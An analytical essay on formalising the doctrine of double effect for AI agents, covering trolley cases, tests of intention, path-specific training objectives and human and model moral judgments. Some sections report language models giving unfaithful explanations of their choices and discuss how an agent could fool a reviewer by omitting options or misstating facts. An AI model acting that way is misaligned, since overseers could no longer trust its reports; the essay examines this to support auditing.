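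The reviewer should fix the list of facts used to describe a case before anyone calculates a verdict, and use the same list for a whole class of cases. For trolley cases, the list could include whether each person is present, what physically happens to them, and whether they die. This stops a designer from treating the collision and the death as one event in the footbridge case while treating the turn and the death as separate events in the switch case. The reviewer should score injuries as well as deaths, and should always count anything that involves a person's body as involving that person.

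The next step is to run the tests on finer and coarser versions of the model. A finer version separates a harm from the event that causes it, and a coarser one merges them. For the two trolley cases, the results are:

| Model | A situation that the model gets wrong | But-for and intention tests | Absence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, with the collision and the death merged | The trolley hits the man and he survives | forbid | forbids |
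| Push, with the collision and the death separate | None considered here | permit | forbids |
| Switch, with the turn and the death merged | The trolley turns onto an empty side track | forbid | forbids |
| Switch, with the turn and the death separate | None considered here | permit | permits |

A model should count only if it is right about the situations that a test depends on. Without this restriction, no test survives every change. The absence test depends on what would happen if the person weren't there. The merged switch model gets this wrong, because it implies that the five would die if the trolley turned onto an empty side track. Once we discard that model, the absence test forbids the push and permits the switch in all the others.

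To apply the but-for and intention tests, we ask what would happen if the man's death were undone or guaranteed while everything that doesn't depend on it stayed the same. The merged footbridge model gives the wrong answer, because in it a man who was hit and survived would not have stopped the trolley. The tests forbade the push in earlier sections only because of that mistake. With accurate models, they permit both acts unless the collision itself counts as a harm.

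A designer who wants the traditional verdicts should therefore add a test of whether the agent uses the victim. The three requirements for direct agency are a reasonable choice because they cause fewer false alarms than entity removal. She would also need information about rights and consent to avoid forbidding jury service.

If acceptable models still disagree, the reviewer should report both verdicts and identify the variable that makes the difference. Forbidding every action on which the models disagree is not always safe, because people could die if a smart home were barred from turning on the lights during a fire. If there are many harms, the reviewer can save work by changing one at a time and trying combinations only for harms that can substitute for one another, such as the deaths of the two men pushed together.

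In the terror raid, the check reveals a disagreement that finer variables for the bodies cannot remove. The absence test counts the bomber as using the civilians if the enemy would know they were gone, but not if they could leave without the enemy finding out. The reviewer would have to report that the verdict depends on what the enemy would believe about an empty city, even though the city is full in the actual raid.

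## When the agent misstates its aim or chooses a harmful side effect

Fixing the variables in advance stops a designer from redescribing a plan to hide its harm. But an agent can still satisfy the doctrine's wording and defeat its purpose by giving a false account of why it acts. An honest agent can do the same by choosing a plan that kills someone as a side effect when a harmless plan would have worked almost as well.

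### Directing the intention

Blaise Pascal ridiculed false accounts of this kind in the seventh of his Provincial Letters, dated April 1656. His targets were Jesuit casuists, theologians who worked out how moral rules apply to particular cases. In the letter, a monk proudly explains to a visitor their method of "directing the intention", in which a person doing something forbidden gives himself a permitted aim. The monk condemns only people who do evil for its own sake.

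The Gospel forbids revenge, for example, so a man who has been slapped may not draw his sword to get even. But he may draw it to protect his honor, and some of the monk's authorities let him kill the other man even if the other man is running away. A son may look forward to his father's death if he does so for the inheritance and not out of hatred. A gentleman may walk in the field where his challenger is waiting and defend himself if the man attacks, because this doesn't count as accepting a duel. The visitor objects that a wounded man feels the blow but doesn't see the aim behind it.

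Pascal chose his examples to discredit the Jesuits. Father Daniel, a Jesuit, later suggested that the casuists had meant the method only for acts that are neither good nor bad in themselves, where everyone agrees that the intention matters. This defense might cover the stroll, but it doesn't cover killing a man over a slap.

The man with the sword fails Mangan's conditions even if he sincerely cares only about his honor and feels no desire for revenge, because killing is still his means of recovering that honor. Anscombe (1961) objected to the whole practice on the same ground in *War and Murder*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which someone kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him and says that he intended only to secure his own future. His claim shows only that he didn't want the death for its own sake.

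Anscombe blamed the abuse on a theory of the mind. She thought that philosophers and theologians since the seventeenth century had treated an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. On that theory, you can make an act lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. Her modern example was the devout bomber who helps to obliterate a city and tells himself that the deaths of innocent people are accidental.

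She still thought the distinction between intending and foreseeing was essential. Without it, someone who refused to do a wicked thing would be the murderer of anyone who died because of the refusal. She also suggested, in effect, a way to identify an agent's aim without relying on what he says. A private person defending himself may use force that will in fact kill his attacker, but he may not lay poison for him. Lethal poison protects him only by killing the attacker, so he can hardly claim that the death was a side effect.

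In another of her examples, some casuists allowed a servant to hold the ladder for his criminal master, so long as he did it only to keep his job. If the master fell ill and stayed at home, the servant would be just as content, provided that he kept the job. He may therefore be telling the truth when he says he doesn't intend the crime. His help is still wrong because it contributes to the crime, and keeping a job is not a grave enough reason for that. The act and proportion conditions have to rule it out, because he would pass even a better test of intention.

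### Preventing the harm

A program that lets an agent enter its own intentions is open to the same abuse. The Terror Bomber, who attacks a military site to kill the people near it, can enter "destroy the site". A natural check is whether he would still attack if something prevented the deaths.

Suppose everyone near the site has moved to a safe shelter, and both the bomber and the enemy know it. As before, the Strategic Bomber values destroying the site at +5, the Terror Bomber values an early surrender at +5, and both value the deaths at -1. Both also value using the fuel at -0.2.

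| Agent | Raid as it is | Raid with everyone in shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Bomber | 5 - 1 - 0.2 = 3.8, attacks | 5 - 0.2 = 4.8, attacks |
| Terror Bomber, site worth nothing to him | 5 - 1 - 0.2 = 3.8, attacks | -0.2, stays home |
| Terror Bomber, site worth 0.5 to him | 5 + 0.5 - 1 - 0.2 = 4.3, attacks | 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3, attacks |

The check exposes the Terror Bomber in the second row but not the one in the third. Gould's Terror Bomber regards the loss of the site as a bonus, and even a small bonus is enough to justify using the fuel. The formal behavioral test, which guarantees outcomes instead of preventing them, identifies him. If the deaths and the destruction of the site were both guaranteed, staying home would be worth 5 + 0.5 - 1 = 4.5, more than 4.3. Guaranteeing only one of them wouldn't keep him at home, so he intends both.

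Preventing the harm also fails to distinguish the two driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog. If a barrier protects the dog, both systems still turn toward the dog, because turning saves the person. To expose the system that likes killing dogs, an observer has to remove the good effect and leave the harm available, for example by putting a dog beside an otherwise empty road. That system turns toward the dog, and the other drives on. But this test works only because the system kills dogs whenever it can, and a system that killed dogs only when it had a good excuse would drive on too.

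How the observer prevents the harm also matters. If the sirens that send people to the shelters also alert the anti-aircraft gunners, the Strategic Bomber may stay home for reasons unrelated to the deaths. The check also faces the problem of closeness in the footbridge case, because the bystander would still push a man who was certain to survive the collision.

An agent that recognizes the test can defeat it. A Terror Bomber who wants his commanders to trust him with later raids might bomb an empty site at a loss of 0.2. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that behavior reveals intention, assuming that the agent adopts the best policy in every altered environment. This bomber may be doing that, but he is planning for several raids while the observer's model contains only one.

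### Asking a language model for its reasons

It would be cheaper to ask the agent why it acted, and a language model can answer at length. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such answers are worth. They had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

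(accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they supply 9 of the 30 missing points, so the score is 30%.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. A reviewer who ignored what a model says about its reasons would therefore lose evidence.

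But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who saw only the first answer would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 followed the principle it stated.

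One pair of answers is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the researchers collected only one answer to each question. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating such single runs as conclusive. But Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same thing on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

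A misleading explanation also need not be a lie. In a task about predicting people's incomes, changing someone's sex or race made almost no difference to how often the models' explanations were misleading, but changing the person's education made misleading explanations about 1.4 times as likely. If the models were hiding prejudice, one would expect the changes to sex or race to have the largest effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most.

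Other research describes failures that would matter more to someone auditing an agent's aims. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews findings that features of a prompt can influence models that never mention them, and that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, denied noticing hints that had affected their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. It also reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor. The Terror Bomber does want the site destroyed, but his entry "destroy the site" also leaves out a key factor.

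Researchers have no settled way to measure any of this. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Asking for an explanation may even change the decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable*. It is safest to treat a stated reason as a prediction. If a model says it went straight because it avoids active measures, the reviewer can change the case and see whether it goes straight again.

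### Harm off the path to the goal

Now suppose the agent is completely honest. An automated railway controller aims to save five people from a runaway trolley, a goal worth 5. It can open a trapdoor that drops a man from the footbridge onto the track, or it can turn the trolley toward a lone workman. Each plan kills one person. Opening the trapdoor carries no penalty, while turning the trolley causes wear with a penalty of 0.05. The controller gives no weight to the deaths, so it prefers the trapdoor.

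Its designers therefore add a penalty of 10 for any harm that serves as a means. The trapdoor is now worth 5 - 10 = -5 and turning the trolley is still worth 4.95, so the controller turns the trolley instead, which still kills one person.

A follower of the doctrine need not object to that, because nobody proposed the doctrine as a way to reduce the number of deaths. But a third plan creates a problem. Suppose the controller can also apply an emergency brake, which saves the five and harms nobody but does 0.1 worth of damage to the wheels.

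| Plan | Deaths | No penalty | Penalty of 10 for harm as a means | Same penalty, and -1 for each death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man | 1 | 5 | -5 | -6 |
| Turn the trolley | 1 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| Brake | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With only the penalty, the controller still turns the trolley. It kills the workman to avoid 0.05 worth of damage to the equipment, and his death is a genuine side effect.

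The proportion condition doesn't prevent this if it only requires the good to outweigh the harm. Turning the trolley has a total value of 3.95 with the death included, so it passes. The condition would stop the controller from killing the workman for a goal worth 0.5, but it only sets a minimum for each plan separately. If the controller may choose whichever passing plan it values most, it will choose the one it values at 4.95.

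The duty to minimize harm does require comparing the plans. The brake saves all five and kills nobody, so the controller should use it. One way to get this result is to count each death as -1 in the score the controller maximizes, as in the last column. The brake then scores higher, 4.9 to 3.95.

Even without the penalty, counting the deaths would be enough to make the controller brake here, because dropping the man would be worth 4, which is less than braking. But if there were no brake, a controller without the penalty would drop the man (4) instead of turning the trolley (3.95), so a designer who wants to follow the doctrine needs to both count the deaths and include the penalty.

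How much an agent must give up to avoid a harm is less clear. Suppose the brake works only with probability p, and the five die if it fails. Braking is then worth 5p - 0.1, which exceeds 3.95 only if p is above 0.81. A stricter rule would always choose the plan that kills the fewest people, but then the controller would do nothing whenever every rescue killed someone, and it would never turn a trolley. To avoid this, the rule has to compare only plans that achieve the goal, and someone has to decide whether using a brake with a 75% chance of success counts as such a plan. Walzer's suggestion that agents should accept extra risk doesn't settle this, because here the five people on the track would bear the risk.

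A penalty on means also gives an agent a reason to turn means into side effects. Ned, who needs the man on the loop to slow his train, could drag a heavy object onto the track behind the man. If the effort counts 0.05 against Ned, he still gains by avoiding a penalty of 10. The man would still die, but his death would be a side effect, as in Oscar's case, because the object would slow the train without him. Under the duty to minimize harm, Ned should also shout to the man to get off the track, since he no longer needs him there once the object is in place.

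Changes to a plan, such as adding a warning, therefore belong on the list of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers' examples of tactical bombing never mention a duty to warn or remove civilians. But the rules of customary international humanitarian law that it cites require attackers to take all feasible precautions and to give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

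Whether an agent takes an easy precaution can also reveal something about its aim. If a warning leads the people near the site to leave, the Strategic Bomber loses nothing as long as it doesn't help the enemy defend the site, but the Terror Bomber loses his reason for the raid. Refusing to give a safe and easy warning is therefore evidence that a bomber wants people to die, though it isn't proof. The railway controller that gives no weight to deaths would also refuse to shout to the workman if shouting took any effort at all. It wouldn't intend his death, but it would still have failed to minimize the harm.

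### Training an agent not to use a harm

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to use a harm during training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose doing this for what they call delicate parts of the world. These are things for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage, such as a person's political beliefs. During training, the agent gets the score it would have earned if the delicate part had stayed as it would be under some default action, whatever the agent actually does to it. In symbols, the objective for an action a is

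U(a, Z as under ā)

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part and ā is the default action.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can get through only if that person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the person counts as still standing on the path after the push, so the short way is worth nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to push the person and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

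For the railway controller, suppose the delicate part is whether each person gets hit and killed, and the default is doing nothing. The man on the footbridge then counts as alive whatever the controller does. His body can't stop the trolley in this calculation, so dropping him is worth 0. Turning the trolley saves the five without anyone's help, so it is worth 4.95. But the workman also counts as alive, so a score of -1 for his death would never be applied. The brake is worth only 4.9, so the controller turns the trolley, with no incentive either to kill the workman or to spare him.

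Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still systematically affect the delicate part as a side effect. The method is safe only if that part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. A workman on a railway line is not stable in this sense, because ordinary operations can easily kill him.

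Their own experiment shows what happens without stability. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in the topics they see. The delicate part was the users' preferences. Training with path-specific objectives slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. The system no longer had a reason to change the preferences, but they still drifted because the articles it showed affected them. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

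Designers can avoid this problem for harms they know how to score, because the definition lets them choose which causal paths count. They can cut only the path from a death to the rescue and leave the path from the death to the score. Dropping the man is then worth 0 - 1 = -1 and turning the trolley is worth 4.95 - 1 = 3.95, so the controller uses the brake, which is worth 4.9. This won't work for political beliefs, which were treated as delicate because nobody could say which changes should count as bad.

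Designers also have to work out what would have happened under the default action. They can't learn this from experiments alone when there are several steps, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation or on further assumptions. Closeness also remains a problem. If the designers mark the man's death as delicate but not the collision, the calculation still includes his body stopping the trolley, so the controller drops him.

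### Keeping the agent from writing the model

Checking the railway controller requires a list of its plans, their costs and what causes what. If the controller supplies this information, it can get a favorable verdict without misstating its aim, either by leaving out the brake or by claiming that the brake works only half the time. The second claim would make braking worth 0.5 × 5 - 0.1 = 2.4, so turning the trolley would look like the better choice.

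Intention depends on the agent's beliefs, so the model has to include them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally. But a nephew who recognized his uncle and steered at him would want a court to use the same model. The court should decide what he believed from evidence such as whether he braked and how well he could see, and not simply accept his description.

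A reviewer can apply the same rule to a machine. The agent may add plans and facts to the list, but it may not remove any, and someone else should test the claims that help its case. For the controller, this means testing the brake. The remaining weakness is that an agent may know more about the railway than any of its reviewers. If it has found a harmless way to stop the trolley and doesn't mention it, the comparison will wrongly show that turning the trolley was the best plan available.

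## Checking the tests against hard cases and human judgment

The entity-removal, but-for and intention tests all give the traditional verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, but their designers knew those verdicts in advance, so other cases are more informative. In this table, "reported" marks a verdict given in the paper that proposed the test, and the other verdicts follow from the definitions.

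| Case | Entity removal | But-for | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | permits (reported) | permits | permits (reported) |
| Footbridge | forbids (reported) | forbids | forbids |
| Ned, with only the man on the loop | forbids | forbids | forbids (reported) |
| Oscar, with a heavy object behind the man | permits | permits | permits |
| Strategic Bomber | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Terror Bomber | forbids | forbids | forbids |
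| Two men pushed with one shove | forbids | permits | forbids |

The table treats the collision and the death as one event. If a model separates them, the but-for and intention tests permit both the push and Ned's act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* reports both results for the loop, and suggests using a single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The table also assumes that the civilian deaths would frighten the enemy into surrendering. If the deaths would have no effect on the war, the first two tests permit both raids.

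The verdicts in the loop cases depend on what slows each train. Whether we remove the man or only the collision that kills him, nothing slows Ned's train, while the heavy object still slows Oscar's. Entity removal and the but-for test therefore forbid Ned's act and permit Oscar's.

For the intention test, suppose that the train is certain to kill the man even if nobody touches the switch. Under Ned's equation, L = D, the five live, so doing nothing is worth 5 - 1 = 4. Throwing the switch is worth the same, so Ned intends the death. Under Oscar's equation, L = A, the five die, so doing nothing is worth -1, and Oscar does not intend the death.

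The tests disagree in a less principled way about the case with two men on the footbridge. Entity removal forbids the shove if a single statement describes it, such as "the agent pushes P3 and P4", because deleting everything that names P3 deletes the whole shove. If the axioms have a separate statement for each man, P4 still stops the trolley after P3 is removed, so the test permits the shove. The but-for test permits it because either man alone would have stopped the trolley. The intention test forbids it if we compare the shove with doing nothing.

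### What the right verdict on the loop is

All three tests forbid Ned's act, but many philosophers think it is permissible. Thomson introduced the looped track in 1985 to make this point. She could not believe that an extra stretch of track behind the workman made a major moral difference, so she thought anyone who may turn the trolley in the ordinary switch case may also turn it onto a loop. If she was right, either the doctrine is wrong about loops or the tests misapply it.

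A defender of the doctrine can reply that the extra track matters because it changes what the bystander needs. At the ordinary switch she can hope that the workman gets clear, but on the loop she has to hope that he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional Catholic version of the doctrine absolutely prohibits causing an innocent person's death for the sake of a good end. If Ned's act falls under that prohibition, no number of lives saved can excuse it.

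The philosopher Frances Kamm suggested a way to permit Ned's act and still forbid the push. Her doctrine of triple effect, set out in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), divides the effects of an action into three kinds instead of two. An agent may intend an effect, acting *in order that* it occur. She may act *because* it will occur, without intending it. Or she may merely foresee it.

In Kamm's example of the middle kind, a host wants to give a party to have fun, but she doesn't want to clean up alone afterward. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help, and she wouldn't give the party otherwise. She gives it because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

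Kamm described the loop similarly. Turning the trolley removes the threat it poses to the five as it heads straight for them. This creates a new threat, because the trolley will come round the loop toward them, but the man's body will stop it. On Kamm's account, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, and would leave it alone otherwise, but she does not turn it in order to hit him.

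We can use two interventions to distinguish acting because of an effect from acting in order that it occur. If preventing the effect would take away the agent's reason to act, she acts because of it. If guaranteeing the effect would make some alternative just as good, she acts in order that it occur, at least in simple cases with one effect at a time. Suppose the fun of a party is worth 3 to the host, and cleaning up alone is worth -4. The party is worth 3 with help but 3 - 4 = -1 without it, so she would cancel if no one would help. But guaranteeing that people will clean her house even if she cancels gives her no reason to cancel, because a clean house without a party is worth 0. She therefore acts because of the help but does not intend it, as Kamm says.

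For the loop, the result depends on how we write the equation for whether the five live. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's equation is L = D, so the five live if the train hits and kills the man. Kamm's description fits L = A ∧ D better, where the five live only if the train leaves the main track and the man then stops it from coming back.

| Ned throws the switch | The train kills the man | Result with L = D | Result with L = A ∧ D |
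|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | five live | five live |
| yes | no | five die | five die |
| no | no | five die | five die |
| no | yes | five live | five die |

The two equations differ only in the last row, where a train that stays on the main track kills a man on the side track. That can't happen, so we couldn't learn which equation is correct by experimenting with trains. But the intention test depends on this row. If the death is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 4 under the first equation and -1 under the second, so Ned intends the death only under the first.

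Imagining that somebody else sends the train onto the loop doesn't distinguish Ned from Oscar. Neither would then have a reason to act, since Oscar's train would hit the heavy object. The footbridge case avoids this problem because the man could fall onto the track without being pushed, and his body would then stop the trolley. This may partly explain why people disagree much more about the loop than about the footbridge.

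Kamm's argument is weaker for Ned than for Thomson's original bystander. Thomson's tracks form a circle, so a trolley that went round would reach the five from the other direction. Ned's side track rejoins the main track before the five. Without the man, throwing the switch would only delay the train, which would then hit the five from the same side. This is hard to see as removing one threat and creating another.

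Triple effect also permits acts that some followers of the ordinary doctrine would reject. In one of Kamm's cases, a bomber can destroy a munitions factory, but the enemy would normally rebuild it at once. The raid will also kill children next door, and their community will be too grief-stricken to rebuild. Kamm thinks he may bomb the factory because of the grief, as long as he does not bomb it in order to cause grief. He depends on the grief as much as the Terror Bomber depends on fear. The difference is that destroying the factory already achieves something he wants, and the grief only keeps the enemy from undoing it.

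### Whether the formal version already covers triple effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through its means condition. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, they explain that triple effect was proposed for cases such as Ned's, where an act seems permissible although it uses harm as a means. They say triple effect permits such an act if the agent does not explicitly intend the harm.

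But their means condition forbids any act in which a bad effect is a means to a good one, even if the agent doesn't intend the bad effect. It therefore forbids the acts that triple effect was supposed to allow. Their version "subsumes" triple effect only in the sense that it is stricter, so any act it permits would also satisfy triple effect as they describe it. The same would be true of any stricter rule, including a total ban on touching switches.

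Dropping the means condition and keeping the others would permit Ned's act, because the program derives intentions only from obligations and Ned has no obligation to kill anyone. But it would also permit the push, which failed only the means condition among those checked in the paper's simulation. To permit Ned's act but not the push, the program would need a better account of intention, and the paper doesn't test one on a loop case.

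Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier program defined intentional killing separately for triple effect, so double and triple effect could give different verdicts on the same case.

### How people judge the same cases

The four cases let us compare the tests with ordinary opinion. Hauser and colleagues found that 89% of respondents permitted the switch, 11% permitted the push, a little over half permitted Ned's act, and about seven in ten permitted Oscar's. The overall pattern fitted double effect and varied little with gender, age or education.

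The order of the answers fits the doctrine better than the percentages do. Most respondents judged Ned's act permissible, although all three tests forbid it. The gap between Ned and Oscar was less than 20 percentage points, compared with 78 between the switch and the push. If Ned and Oscar differ only in whether the man is a means, most of the 78-point gap probably comes from something else, such as physical contact or the creation of a new threat.

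Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) separated some of these influences with a larger set of stories. Each person rated harmful actions and omissions in 32 scenarios, presented in two blocks of 16. Some pairs of stories differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, others in whether it involved physical contact, and others in whether the agent acted or failed to act. Each of these differences affected the ratings, so a harm's role as a means seems to matter to people even when contact doesn't vary. The participants were 37 years old on average, 88% listed English as their main language, and a quarter had formally studied moral philosophy, so they don't represent people in general.

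*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), a much larger international study, found the same order as Hauser and colleagues. In every country, people found the switch most acceptable, the loop less acceptable and the footbridge least acceptable. The levels of acceptance varied considerably between countries, so the study supports a widely shared ranking but not a shared threshold for what is acceptable.

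People also respond to facts that the doctrine ignores. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe experiments in which Kleiman-Weiner and others varied who was on the main track. When only one person was there, people found it more permissible to turn the trolley onto someone else to save the agent's brother than to save a stranger. For an impartial observer, saving one person and killing another scores 1 - 1 = 0, so the act fails the proportion condition in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think people take the agent's own utility into account, and the agent presumably gains more from saving a brother.

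The wording of the survey question also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by Cushman in which people judged whether an act was wrong largely by what the agent believed and wanted, but also considered what the agent caused when judging punishment. A survey that asked how severely to punish Ned would therefore be a poor check on a test of whether he may act.

### Why people's labels of intention are not neutral

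Asking people what each agent intended is an unreliable way to check the intention column, because their answers depend partly on whether they approve of the result, as Joshua Knobe's research showed. In his best-known experiment, published in 2003, the chairman of a company approves a new program to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. When Knobe asked people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. When he told other people the same story, except that the program would help the environment, only 23% said that the chairman helped it intentionally.

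The chairman has the same attitude in both versions, so the formal test gives the same result for both. Suppose the profit is worth 5 to him and the environment is worth nothing. If the profit were guaranteed whatever he chose, he would have no reason to approve the program. If only the effect on the environment were guaranteed, he would still approve it. He therefore intends the profit but not the harm or the help. The test would match the survey result for the help but not for the harm.

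Doing something "intentionally" may well not be quite the same as intending it, and the survey covered only the first. That would make the survey less useful as a check, since the doctrine is about what people intend. Using the survey answers as labels would also be circular, because people may already have used their view of the act to decide what was intentional.

### Doubts about the switch

Even the verdict that the bystander may throw the ordinary switch is disputed. Thomson came to reject it in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), where she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto herself. Few people would say that she must do so, because nobody has to give up her own life to save five strangers. But Thomson argued that if the bystander would not sacrifice her own life to save the five, she may not sacrifice the workman's instead. Thomson held that this is also true in the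 original case, where the bystander cannot turn the trolley onto herself. Her objection does not depend on whether the workman's death is a means or a side effect.

Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the doctrine, instead questions whether a single principle explains all the judgments that people cite in support of double effect. If the switch is permissible, the reason may have little to do with the workman's death being a side effect.

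One of Foot's examples from 1967 shows why this is plausible. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death is of no use to anyone, and the total is again 5 - 1 = +4. All three tests permit the hospital to make the gas. Removing the sixth patient from the axioms or undoing his death still leaves the five cured, and guaranteeing his death would not give the staff a reason to stop. Yet Foot thought making the gas was wrong.

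Foot explained her judgment by distinguishing a duty not to harm people from a weaker duty to help them. Others might point out that the trolley already threatens somebody, while the hospital creates a new threat. On either explanation, a program could pass every case in the table and still poison the sixth patient. The tests can show that a harm was not a means or not intended, but anyone relying on them needs a further reason to think the act is permissible.

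### How language models judge means and side effects

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also compared language models with people on these questions. The researchers took 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people online. Two experts then labeled the features of each dilemma, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

Nie and colleagues measured the effect of a feature by taking the average probability of answering "yes, this is permissible" across all stories with the feature and subtracting the average across stories with its opposite. For example, a model that permitted 60% of the harms that were side effects and 50% of those that were means would score 0.1 in favor of side effects. People were more willing to permit harms that were side effects, but none of the language models showed a clear preference either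 way. However, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, like people, were less likely to permit harm by personal force, such as pushing someone.

The models may have noticed that a harm was a means but given this no weight. After seeing a few examples, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models labeled the moral features of the stories correctly 70.9% of the time, although this figure combines all five features. Nie and colleagues read the larger models' explanations for some answers that differed from people's and found that these models tended to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have saved more people.

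Overall agreement with people was also low. Nie and colleagues sorted answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and the best model, GPT-4, matched the human category in 41.9% of the 62 moral stories. People were almost evenly divided on 29 of those stories. The method also compares averages over stories that can differ in other ways, so it is a less direct test than a matched pair like Ned and Oscar. All of these models are now obsolete, and the results may not hold for current ones.

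A paper from June 2026 looks more directly relevant, because its researchers trained language models on a written constitution with an article about double effect. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four constitutions and trained separate copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each. Article V of the deontological constitution says that intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, while foreseeing it as a side effect is potentially permissible. (Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and constraints and not only by their outcomes.)

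Del Pinal and colleagues first trained the small model to be helpful, without any safety training, and collected its answers to harmful requests. A larger model then criticized and revised those answers using the constitution's principles. Finally, the small model was trained on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers covered many kinds of harmful request in some versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in others.

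Before training, 92.1% of the model's answers to 240 harmful requests were harmful. Training on many kinds of request with the deontological constitution reduced this to 6.3%. Training on harassment alone reduced it to 22.8%, although most of the test requests were about other subjects.

Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they endorsed various ethical statements. The original model agreed with the deontological position on 63% of the 100 statements about deontology. The model trained on harassment alone agreed on 96%, but the one trained on many kinds of request stayed at 63%. The broader training did lower agreement with utilitarian positions, from 61% to 16%.

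None of these results bears on Article V in particular. In one training request, someone asks for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation. That person wants the harm, so a model can refuse without knowing how to treat harm that is only a side effect. After revision, the larger model refused this request under all four constitutions, including the consequentialist one. Del Pinal and colleagues print criticisms for this request based on the deontological constitution, and these cite the bans on wrongdoing and on using people merely as means, but not the article on double effect.

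The ethical statements don't test it either. One endorses doing the morally correct thing "without consideration for what the consequences may be". A follower of double effect could not accept this without qualification, because the proportion condition requires weighing good consequences against bad ones. A model could therefore score highly on deontology by agreeing with a principle that conflicts with the doctrine.

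To find out whether Article V makes a difference, researchers could train one model with it and another without it, then give both matched pairs such as Ned's and Oscar's cases. The two models might respond alike because the second had learned the distinction from other articles, since Article II already forbids intentional harm to innocents and Article VII forbids using a person merely as a means. Training a third model without any of the three articles would help to show whether this had happened.
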